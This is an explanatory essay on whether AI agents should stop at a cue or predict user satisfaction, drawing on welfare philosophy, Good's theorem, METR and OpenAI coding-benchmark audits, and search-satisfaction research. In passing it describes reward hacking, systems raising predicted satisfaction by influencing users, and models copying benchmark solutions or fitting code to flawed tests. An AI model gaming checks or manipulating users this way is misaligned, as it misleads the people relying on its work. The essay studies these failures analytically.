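# Predicting User Satisfaction Versus Stopping at a Cue

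## Two kinds of machine and three meanings of satisfaction

Software that does a task for someone has to stop at some point, and its designers can decide when in two ways. They can choose a cue, which is an observable event such as a click, a passed test or a typed "thanks", and have the software treat the task as done when that event occurs, regardless of anything else. Or they can give the software a satisfaction predictor, a model that estimates from the result and its context how likely the user is to be satisfied, and have it continue, change course or stop based on the estimate. The argument for the predictor is that it can follow what people want more closely. How far that is true depends partly on machine learning and partly on the older philosophical question of what it means to get what one wants.

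Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book her a hotel room for a conference. An assistant that works from a cue fills in the form, pays, and stops when the confirmation message arrives, even if the room is for the wrong date, an hour from the venue, or above a nightclub. An assistant with a satisfaction predictor considers the same booking alongside the request, the map and perhaps the traveller's past stays, and estimates the probability that she will be satisfied. If the probability is low, it keeps looking or asks her a question. It still uses the confirmation message as evidence, since she is unlikely to be satisfied without a confirmed room. Both assistants may observe the same events, but only the first treats the confirmation message as enough to end the task.

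The number is useful only if it is roughly right. The usual standard is calibration: of the bookings the predictor gives an 80% chance of satisfying the traveller, about 80% should satisfy her.

The choice between a cue and a predictor hardly came up with older software. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts traditional interfaces, where the user picks an operation such as deleting a word, with current AI systems, where she describes an outcome and leaves the steps to the machine. When the task is to delete a word, the word's disappearance is a cue and also nearly everything the user wanted. The paper's example of a request to an AI system, "Write me a TODO app", omits most of what she wants, including the programming language, the devices the app should run on and its features, and a cue such as "the code runs" doesn't cover these either.

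She also has to check the result, which can be hard. Terry and colleagues give the example of a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim about the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and could not certify it. A user may well be pleased with a result long before she can tell whether it is good.

### Proxies, rewards and pressure

The confirmation message and the predicted chance of satisfaction are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the traveller cares about. The comparison is therefore between a crude proxy, the message, and a richer one, the prediction.

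When ratings are scarce, designers can train a predictor on implicit feedback, which is behaviour they read as evidence of satisfaction, such as how long someone spends on an answer, whether she keeps an edit, or whether she types the same request again. But behaviour can be misleading evidence. In *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, the philosopher Heathwood (2014) separates two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she voluntarily does, while in the other sense she wants only what genuinely appeals to her. A guest who stays in a bad room because it is midnight and every other hotel is full wants to stay there only in the behavioural sense.

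Developers can use predictions of user satisfaction to train a system as well as to decide when it should stop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a system's outputs, and a reward model learns to score outputs as those people would. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the ratings come from users, the reward model is in effect a predictor of user satisfaction.

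The method was developed around tasks for which nobody can easily write down what a good result is. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the name of the current US president, the better poem can't be looked up, so human judgement has to serve as an indirect measure. Lambert acknowledges that the reward model reduces a text to a single number, although people judge texts along many dimensions at once. The mathematics of reinforcement learning also assumes a fixed reward, while human preferences drift, possibly even during one long session of labelling examples.

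Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for high-scoring outputs, or how hard training pushes it towards them. An assistant that picks the hotel with the best predicted satisfaction from five options puts a little pressure on the predictor. Picking from a hundred thousand listings applies far more, and is more likely to turn up the rare listing that the predictor badly overrates. In trained systems the extreme case is reward hacking, where a system scores highly without doing what the score is meant to measure.

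### Reported, felt, fulfilled

"Satisfaction" can mean at least three things. Reported satisfaction is what the user says or signals, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Felt satisfaction is her state of mind about the result, whether or not she reports it. Preference fulfilment is the world being as she wants it, whether or not she knows it or feels anything about it. The three usually occur together, which is why one word is used for all of them, but each can occur without the others.

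The traveller checks out after a sleepless night above the nightclub. She has to pick a rating on a screen before she can get her receipt, and she taps five stars to get past it. She has reported satisfaction, but she isn't satisfied in any other sense.

In another version of the example, the room is quiet, and she cares most about staying somewhere that pays its cleaners properly. The hotel lies on its website that it does. She goes home content and leaves no rating, even though the hotel didn't meet the condition that mattered most to her.

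Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* quotes Derek Parfit's standard example of fulfilment alone. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. His desire is fulfilled, but he has no feeling of satisfaction to report.

Parfit's case belongs to a long argument about welfare, meaning what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether they want them or not. Desire theorists hold that what is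 good for people is getting what they want. In the simplest version that Heathwood (2006) considers in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, a person S has a satisfied desire when S wants *p* and *p* is true, where *p* can stand for any way the world might be. A fact satisfies a desire in roughly the sense in which a number satisfies an equation. S doesn't have to feel anything, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) also explains.

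Heathwood himself defends a different theory. He agrees with Parfit that a cure nobody tells you about does not make your life go better, and he replaces the second condition, so that S must desire that *p* and *believe* that *p*. Each such case adds to S's welfare in proportion to the strength of the desire, and each case where S believes the desire is frustrated subtracts in the same way. The welfare in a life is the sum. Only things that S wants for their own sake count. If the traveller's wish for a quiet night has a strength of 5 and her wish about the cleaners has a strength of 3, his theory gives 8, because she believes that she got both. The simpler theory applies the same arithmetic to the facts and gives 5 − 3 = 2.

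Many people find the 8 hard to accept. Many would say that a person whose spouse has an affair is worse off even if the affair never comes to light. A later paper, *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, requires both that the world be as the person wants and that she be aware of it. But we can choose between a cue and a predictor without settling this dispute. All sides grant that *p* can be true without your believing it, and that you can believe *p* when it is false. They disagree about whether the truth of *p* or the belief is what's good for you. The traveller asked for a hotel that pays its cleaners, so an assistant that only makes her believe she has one has not done what she asked.

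The best-known attempt to show that people care about the difference is the thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached and don't know you are there. He expects you to refuse to plug in for life, because you want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, and because you want to be a certain sort of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not.

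His 1989 version adds a case closer to ordinary life. Few of us would wish our children a life of great contentment in which critics only pretend to admire their work, a seemingly faithful partner has secret affairs and seemingly loving children detest them. The person living that life is pleased because he believes he has admiration, fidelity and love, and he wants to actually have them. A machine that aimed only at felt satisfaction would give this life the same score as one in which those beliefs were true.

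Nozick wanted to show that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone desires it. This section needs only the weaker claim that people want things besides experiences. The survey evidence for even that claim is mixed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of the participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers declined to plug in, but about a third of those who declined seemed to be ignoring the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. When Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave, only 13% chose reality. His sample was small, but Weijers found something similar when he asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life plugged in, with 55% choosing the machine for her. The favoured explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to leave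 things as they are.

These results weaken the argument against hedonism, which relies on a steady preference for reality. They do much less to weaken the distinction between feeling and fact, since someone who would choose the machine can still tell the two apart. They do suggest that how much people care about the difference depends on how the question is framed, which makes it harder to infer a preference from an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for a person whose desires concern only her own experiences, the desire theory becomes a theory about mental states. Some requests are close to this case. Someone who asks for a funny film mostly wants to be amused, so felt satisfaction is nearly the whole target.

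Preference fulfilment also leaves open which of a person's preferences count. Heathwood describes craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists respond by counting only what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. Desires also change: someone may want for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and dread it when the day comes. People who work on AI face the same choice of targets, and Terry and colleagues quote Iason Gabriel's list of the candidates: "instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values". Preference fulfilment in the plain sense concerns what the user actually wants, even if she is missing relevant facts, and this is easier to measure than what she would want if she knew them.

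### Wiener's warning

The worry about giving a machine the wrong target is much older than chatbots. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and Wiener imagined the same technique applied to war. A machine that trains on a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country actually wants may win "a nominal victory on points" and lose the country.

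Wiener's more everyday example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work.

Wiener concludes that if we use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for us to get the information we need to intervene in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A poor booking, for example, does less harm when the traveller has a week to cancel for free than when the room is non-refundable. Being able to stop the machine is also not enough if the operator doesn't know when to stop it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with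 ataxia, who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are, even though his muscles work. The factory owner could have switched off the line on any day of those six months, but he did not know that he should.

A confirmation message is an imitation of a good booking in this sense, and a high predicted chance of satisfaction is a closer imitation. The warning applies to both, so the case for the predictor has to be comparative. Predicting satisfaction tracks what people want better than a cue does, under certain conditions. The predictor must be reasonably well calibrated. The ratings and behaviour it learns from must reflect what people feel, and those feelings must correspond to how things are. The system must not optimise the prediction so hard that it mostly finds cases where the prediction is wrong, and it must not be able to raise predicted satisfaction by influencing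 the user instead of doing the task better. If any of these conditions fails, the predictor may serve the traveller worse than the confirmation message would.

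## Why a cue alone is a poor rule for stopping

A hotel's confirmation message is evidence that the booking is right, but how strong that evidence is depends on the circumstances. If the traveller takes the same room at the same hotel every year, a confirmed booking is almost certainly right. If the city has two hotels with almost the same name, the confirmation is much weaker evidence, because the wrong hotel would send one too. An assistant that relies on the cue stops in both cases, while one that predicts the traveller's satisfaction can stop in the first and check the booking again in the second.

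### The booking in numbers

We call a booking right if the traveller will be satisfied with it, and we assume for now that her satisfaction matches the facts. Before any message arrives, 60% of the assistant's bookings are right. A right booking leads to a confirmation with probability 0.9, since emails sometimes get lost, and a wrong booking leads to one with probability 0.5.

Out of 100 bookings, then, 60 are right, and 54 of those bring a confirmation. The other 40 are wrong, and 20 of those bring one too. So 54 of the 74 confirmed bookings are right, which makes the probability that a confirmed booking is right about 0.73.

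An assistant that stops at the confirmation message makes two kinds of mistake. In 20 cases out of 100, it stops with a wrong booking (a false "done"). In another 6, the booking is right but no message comes (a false "not done"), so the assistant carries on and perhaps books a second room.

To see what the mistakes cost, we need some payoffs. Stopping with a right booking is worth +10 and stopping with a wrong one is worth −10. The assistant can also run a check before it stops, for example by phoning the hotel and rebooking if something is off. A check costs 1 and repairs 80% of wrong bookings. If *p* is the probability that the booking is right, the two options are worth:

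- Stop now: 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10
- Check first: 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) − 1 = 5 + 4*p*

At a probability of 0.73, stopping yields about 4.6 and checking about 7.9. Stopping is better only when *p* is above 15/16, or 0.9375. The threshold is this high because a check raises the average value of a wrong booking from −10 to +6, a gain of 16, and subtracts only 1 whether the booking is right or wrong, so checking is better whenever the chance of a wrong booking is more than one in sixteen.

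The same message can lead to different decisions when the starting probability changes:

| Situation | Chance of being right before the message | Chance after it | Value of stopping | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hotel as last year | 0.95 | 0.97 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Ordinary booking | 0.60 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Two hotels with similar names | 0.30 | 0.44 | −1.3 | 6.7 |

In every row, the confirmation is 1.8 times as likely for a right booking as for a wrong one (0.9 divided by 0.5), so it multiplies the odds that the booking is right by 1.8. For the ordinary booking, this raises the odds from 1.5:1 to 2.7:1, but with these payoffs the odds must be at least 15:1 to justify stopping. A confirmation this weak is enough only if the booking was already about 89% likely to be right.

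The multiplier can also change. Some booking sites make the customer type the dates twice and check them against the event she is attending. If only 5% of wrong bookings got through such a site, its confirmation would multiply the odds by 18, and the assistant could safely stop there even for an ordinary booking.

### One input and a fixed threshold

A predictor becomes a stopping rule once its designer sets a threshold and the assistant stops when the estimated probability reaches it. If the predictor's only input is whether the confirmation has arrived, it has two possible estimates, 0.73 with the message and about 0.23 without it. With any threshold between those numbers, such as 0.5, the assistant stops exactly when the confirmation arrives, just as the cue machine does.

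So a designer who picks a cue has in effect made an estimate and chosen a threshold. In the hotel example he has chosen badly. A one-input predictor with the correct threshold of 0.9375 has no more information than the cue machine, but it would check every booking instead of stopping at an ordinary confirmation, and would earn 7.9 instead of 4.6. Further inputs help the assistant identify the bookings that don't need the check and skip it for those.

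The main argument for the predictor is that it can follow the same policy as the cue machine, so if its probabilities are sound, it should do at least as well on average.

### Good's theorem

A theorem in decision theory makes this point precise. It came out of a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 about a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything we know about the race, including the jockey. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second.

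The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note of 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out his proof. An agent must choose one of several acts Aⱼ without knowing which of several hypotheses Hᵢ is true, and uᵢⱼ is the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. She can choose now, or she can first make an observation that costs nothing and has possible outcomes Eₖ. Her expected utility is then one of the following:

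- Choosing now: maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ
- Looking first: Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ

The probability of each hypothesis is the weighted average of its probabilities after each outcome, so the first line is equal to maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ. Both lines now contain the same terms and differ only in the position of "max". An agent who chooses now picks one act for all outcomes, while an agent who looks first picks the best act for each outcome and can still pick the same act every time. The agent who looks first therefore can't do worse in expectation, and she does better unless a single act is best whatever the outcome.

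In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to raise total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second plan yields at least as much income in every state, so it yields at least as much overall.

Others proved similar results before Good. Torsell traces earlier versions to Leonard Savage's 1954 book and to a two-page note by Frank Ramsey that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Torsell focuses on a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, which compares the gains of a bettor who has more information with those of a bettor who has less.

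In the hotel example, the free observation could be reading the confirmation email. Suppose the date and address in the email match the request in 90% of correct bookings and 5% of wrong ones. After a match, the probability that a confirmed booking is correct rises to 0.98, and the assistant should stop. After a mismatch, it falls to 0.22, and the assistant should run the check. This policy is worth about 8.4 per confirmed booking, against 7.9 for checking every time. If the details matched in 30% of wrong bookings instead of 5%, a match would raise the probability only to 0.89. The assistant would then run the check either way, so reading the email would add no value.

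### What the theorem needs

Reading an email takes the assistant very little time, but the theorem applies only to evidence that is free in every respect. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. They also stress that the expected gain is not guaranteed, since a reliable tip can still mislead in a particular case.

The expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, so the theorem can't protect an assistant whose probabilities are wrong. If the assistant misreads the request and books the wrong date, the email will match its misreading. Because of errors like this, half of wrong bookings produce a match, but the assistant assumes only 5% do. It stops after each match with an estimate of 0.98, when the true figure is 0.83. Its policy earns about 6.5, less than it would earn by checking every booking. A predictor can even do worse than the cue in the easy case of last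 year's hotel. If it wrongly gives a confirmed booking there a probability of 0.80, it runs a check that isn't worthwhile.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists other assumptions in the proof, including that making an observation must not affect what the agent is observing. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. An assistant makes the same mistake if it wakes the traveller at two in the morning to ask whether she is happy with her room.

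Sometimes just knowing the answer makes a person worse off. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can find out for free who the novel's villain is. She would enjoy the novel more than the biography, but only if she doesn't know the villain. Once she knows, she would rather read the biography, so it is rational for her to turn the information down.

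The proof also assumes that the agent knows she will handle the evidence properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns the right lesson from the evidence and then picks the worst act. Neither has reason to want the experiment. An ordinary software equivalent of the loser is a system that estimates satisfaction well, but in which the part that decides when to stop doesn't use the estimate properly.

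Ahmed and Salow add a stranger case, in which the agent does everything right and still loses money because of looking. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions. A glance tells you the hand's position only to within one step. You can bet on "odd" or "even" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Without looking, you give each a probability of one half and buy neither bet. If the hand is at 53 and you look, you can narrow its position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you give "even" a probability of two thirds, buy that bet and lose. If the hand is on an even number and you look, you bet on "odd" and lose for the same reason.

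The example assumes that you can't tell exactly which three positions the glance left open, which is a disputed view of perception. If you could tell, you could work out that the hand was on the middle one. The problem can also be described as poor calibration, because claims that are 67% probable given the glance are never true. A designer who compared the estimates with what happened would discover this, but the person looking at the clock could not.

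### Where a cue is the better choice

Cues are easy to observe, and whether to stop at one or predict satisfaction depends on costs. At a probability of 0.73, the check gains about 4.3 on average, before subtracting its cost of 1. If it cost 5, the assistant should stop at the confirmation. A predictor also costs money to build, run and keep calibrated, and that money is wasted where nearly all confirmed bookings are right or on simple tasks like deleting a word.

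Cues are also easier to audit. If the assistant stopped after making a bad booking, its owner can check whether a confirmation arrived and then change the rule. With a learned predictor, the owner may find it hard to work out why the predicted satisfaction was high.

A third advantage of a cue machine is that people can foresee what it will do. A traveller who knows that her assistant always stops at the confirmation can make a habit of reading the email herself. An assistant that sometimes stops there and sometimes goes on to rebook is harder to plan around. One of Schwarz's puzzles has this structure. A psychologist works out which of two boxes you would take without any information, and puts a dollar in it. Someone then offers you a free note, 90% reliable, that names the box with the dollar. If you ignore the note, you get the dollar for certain. If you read it, you will follow it, and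 your expected gain drops to 90 cents. Reading the note leaves you worse off because the psychologist has already placed the dollar according to what you would do without it.

For reasons like these, a designer may want to keep a cue as a minimum requirement and let the predictor decide only whether to do more. The assistant would never stop without a confirmation, and it would stop with one only if the estimate was also high enough. (A human command to stop is a different matter, since it is an instruction and not just evidence about the booking.)

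### When the cue is a passed test

The hotel numbers are invented. Software is the best place to find real ones, because it has an obvious cue and people have measured how good that cue is. Programmers write tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. A coding agent can treat a task as finished when the tests pass. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, explains in its *Research Update* (2025) that tests are attractive because they are quick to run, anyone can reuse them, and no human has to look at the code.

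METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, or 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's early-2025 model, attempted all of them without seeing the tests that the human developers had written. Its code passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that a project could accept without changes.

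Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, so the direct evidence about a false "done" comes from just those four. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task originally took. METR calls these time estimates very rough.

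Submissions that failed the tests had faults outside the core function about as often as those that passed. For example, 73% of the failed submissions had formatting faults, against 75% of those that passed, and 89% had documentation faults, against 75%. With so few cases, the exact figures mean little. But if they are roughly right, a passed test is good evidence that the code works and almost no evidence about the project's other requirements. In the terms of the hotel example, passing multiplies the odds of good formatting by about one, which leaves them almost unchanged.

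METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a later, larger study with better judges. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI. Maintainers decide which patches, or proposed code changes, to merge (accept) into a project. METR did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written a patch. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, in which a patch counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests.

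About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the problem. If half of all passes are false, then under the hotel's payoffs, stopping at a pass would be worth 0 and checking first would be worth 7.

The maintainers' verdicts were also noisy. METR gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI scores by this baseline, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores. A maintainer's verdict is reported satisfaction, and a predictor trained on such verdicts would learn some of the noise along with the judgement.

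The models may have been able to write acceptable code despite the gap. METR notes that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. It also expects better instructions to fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and later models may do better. METR found weak signs that the maintainers' score was rising more slowly than the test score, but that result disappears when the sample includes only the best model at each date.

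The reasons for rejection support the argument for a predictor. An agent can see from the patch and the project whether the patch has documentation and follows the style of the files around it. If the agent stops when a test passes, it ignores this evidence, which takes almost no effort to read. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence of good code from some models than from others, and a fixed rule can't account for this.

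### Right answers that fail the test

The opposite error, a false "not done", was rare in the same study. METR had the maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 problems. They found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much worse figure. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 older problems and keep 500. For the new audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of these problems.

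In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to fix a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so they crash on a correct patch that uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description had left out. In one of these problems, the tests cover all three faults that the human patch fixed in a mathematical function, but the description mentions only one.

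The two results are less contradictory than they look, because OpenAI audited only the problems that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests should be more common. The audit found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the problems it did not cover.

As agents improve, a failed test becomes weaker evidence that the work is unfinished. For a rough calculation, suppose flawed tests reject every correct solution to 16% of problems, and the tests otherwise make no mistakes. About 6% of the rejected solutions would be correct for an agent that solves 30% of problems, compared with about 59% for an agent that solves 90%. An agent that keeps working until every test passes will therefore spend more of its effort fitting its code to the flaws in the tests as it gets better at solving problems.

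OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers thought almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly require, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A patch like that may be good for the person who asked for it, but passing is weak evidence of how well the model will do on a problem it hasn't seen.

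OpenAI recommended that developers move to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 of them broken, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit of the full set, reported in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

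Both kinds of error appear in this benchmark. Some tests are so strict that correct patches fail, and others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch passes. The human engineers found tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. According to OpenAI, these faults arise because developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them to define what any acceptable solution must do. The audits also illustrate the advantage of a cue that people can inspect, since reviewers could find the exact line that made a test unfair, although doing so took several large campaigns of human review.

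A test can also pass when the agent hasn't done the work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. In several runs of METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs. A user with a new problem has no finished solution for the agent to copy.

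An agent that predicted its own success would need to notice such things before it stopped. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing AI agents, sets similar requirements for designers. An agent should track the progress of a task, detect whether it has succeeded, and know when to call for human help. It should also learn and predict the particular user's preferences. D'Oro and colleagues hope that others will build benchmarks to measure these abilities. To be useful here, a benchmark would have to test calibration as well as accuracy, because with the hotel's payoffs, an agent that rates its work at 95% skips the check, which is a mistake if the true figure is 80%.

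## How satisfaction is inferred from what people do

Search companies had to predict satisfaction long before coding agents existed, because few people rate a page of search results. But all users leave a record of clicks, pauses and repeated searches. To build a satisfaction predictor, developers log this behaviour and label part of it, either by asking users how satisfied they were or by paying judges to guess. They then fit a model that estimates the label from the behaviour, and test it on people whose data was not used to fit it. If they tested it on the same people, the model could score well just by learning that certain users always give five stars.

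### Thirty seconds of reading

People often click a result just because it is at the top of the list or has an enticing caption, so a click is weak evidence of satisfaction. The time they then spend on the page is better evidence. In 2005, Steve Fox and colleagues proposed a threshold that became the usual rule, which counts a click as a success if the searcher stays for at least 30 seconds. Used this way, reading time is a cue, because a 30-second stay counts as satisfaction whatever the page is about.

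Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, describe two clicks that the rule misclassifies. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" was dissatisfied after 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, while someone who wanted a side dish for chicken parm was satisfied after 19 seconds. Because the time people need depends on the page's topic, length and reading level, Kim and colleagues grouped clicks by such features and estimated, for each group, how long satisfied and dissatisfied searchers stay. Their model compares a new click with both patterns. In the terms of the hotel example, half a minute of reading multiplies the odds of satisfaction by a different number on a recipe page than on a medical page.

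Judges looked at each search and page and guessed how satisfied the searcher had been. They marked 82.8% of the clicks as satisfied. A model trained on such imbalanced data tends to miss the rarer class, so Kim and colleagues randomly dropped satisfied clicks until the two classes were equal. Balancing the data makes failures easier to find but distorts the model's probabilities. If a model calibrated on the balanced data gives a click a 50% chance of being satisfied, the true figure in ordinary traffic is about 83%. The estimate needs to be corrected before an assistant can compare it with a stopping threshold.

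Judges are also expensive, and 3,204 labelled clicks were too few to estimate reading times for each group. Kim and colleagues therefore took 104,000 more clicks for that step and labelled them by behaviour alone. They counted a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then rephrased the query, and as satisfied otherwise. They call this a crude estimate and kept it out of the final test, in which their model beat methods that relied on reading time and other standard signals. But part of the model still learned to predict one behaviour from another, without using anyone's opinion of the result.

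### Leaving without a click

If a searcher leaves the results page without clicking, there is no reading time to measure. Search companies generally took this abandonment as a bad sign until *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009) pointed to searches where the results page itself contains the answer, such as tomorrow's weather. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, quote a 2009 estimate that 36% of abandoned mobile searches in the US were probably successes of this kind, compared with 14.3% on desktop computers. Abandonment can also be unrelated to satisfaction, as it was in one in five cases in *Leaving So Soon?* (2012).

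Williams and colleagues used signals a phone can record without a click to separate good abandonment from bad. They measured swipes and estimated how long someone had read an answer by multiplying the time it was visible by the share of the screen it filled, so an answer filling half the screen for ten seconds counts as five seconds of reading. Their data came from 60 people who did five small tasks, such as finding a sports score, and from 3,895 logged searches that paid judges labelled.

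Their model distinguished good from bad abandonment with 75% accuracy, significantly better than a model that used only the queries and the course of the session. The individual signals were weak. More swiping went with slightly lower satisfaction (correlations around −0.1), and total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. The labels are also uncertain, since the first two judges of a search agreed only 73% of the time.

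Leaving is ambiguous because people stop searching for different reasons. Piwowarski, Dupret and Lalmas (2012), in *Beyond Cumulated Gain and Average Precision*, put this into a formula. A user goes down a list of results one by one. Let *pₖ* be the probability that she stops at result *k*, given that she got that far, and let *sₖ* be her expected satisfaction, between 0 and 1, if she stops there. Her expected satisfaction with the whole search is then:

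E[S] = Σₖ (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₖ*₋₁) · *pₖ* · *sₖ*

Each term is the chance of getting to result *k* and stopping there, multiplied by the user's satisfaction at that point, *sₖ*. Suppose half of all users stop at the first result with a satisfaction of 0.9, half of the rest stop at the second with 0.6, and the others give up at the third with 0.2. The expected satisfaction is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.65. A system that treats stopping as success in effect sets every *sₖ* to 1 and gives the same list a perfect score.

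Piwowarski and colleagues propose that stopping depends on how much effort the user is willing to spend finding another useful document and how much she expects it to take. She may stop because she has nearly all she needs, or because the last few results were so poor that she no longer expects a good one. The satisfaction term also depends on the task. Somebody who wants a particular website needs only one correct page, while somebody researching a subject needs several. Piwowarski and colleagues leave open how to estimate *pₖ* and *sₖ*, though they suggest that query logs could help test a model of stopping.

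### Asking Alexa's users

A voice assistant can ask people directly whether they are satisfied. Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, describe a system in which Amazon's Alexa sometimes followed an answer with "Did I answer your question?" Asking every time would annoy people, so Alexa asked in only 0.01% of eligible cases, which still produced 1.3 million data points. Amazon also had 500,000 exchanges labelled by trained annotators, who can't see what the user was trying to do and have to guess.

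The system checks three sources in order. If the user gave a clear yes or no, it uses that. If not, a model trained on such answers predicts what the user would have said. If this model is not confident, or the request is of a type that Alexa never asks about, the system uses a second model trained on the annotators' labels. Both models use the words of the conversation, the surrounding exchanges, and details such as the device and the time. The engineers removed the question and the user's reply from the first model's input so it had to learn from the rest of the conversation.

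Both models detect dissatisfaction, since engineers can use it to find what to fix. When the annotation-trained model was used alone, 77% of the exchanges it flagged were dissatisfying, and it found 47% of all dissatisfying exchanges. The full system raised these figures to 81% and 60%. Almost all of the gain came from the model that predicts users' answers. The answers themselves changed almost nothing because they were so rare, at a rate of 0.01%.

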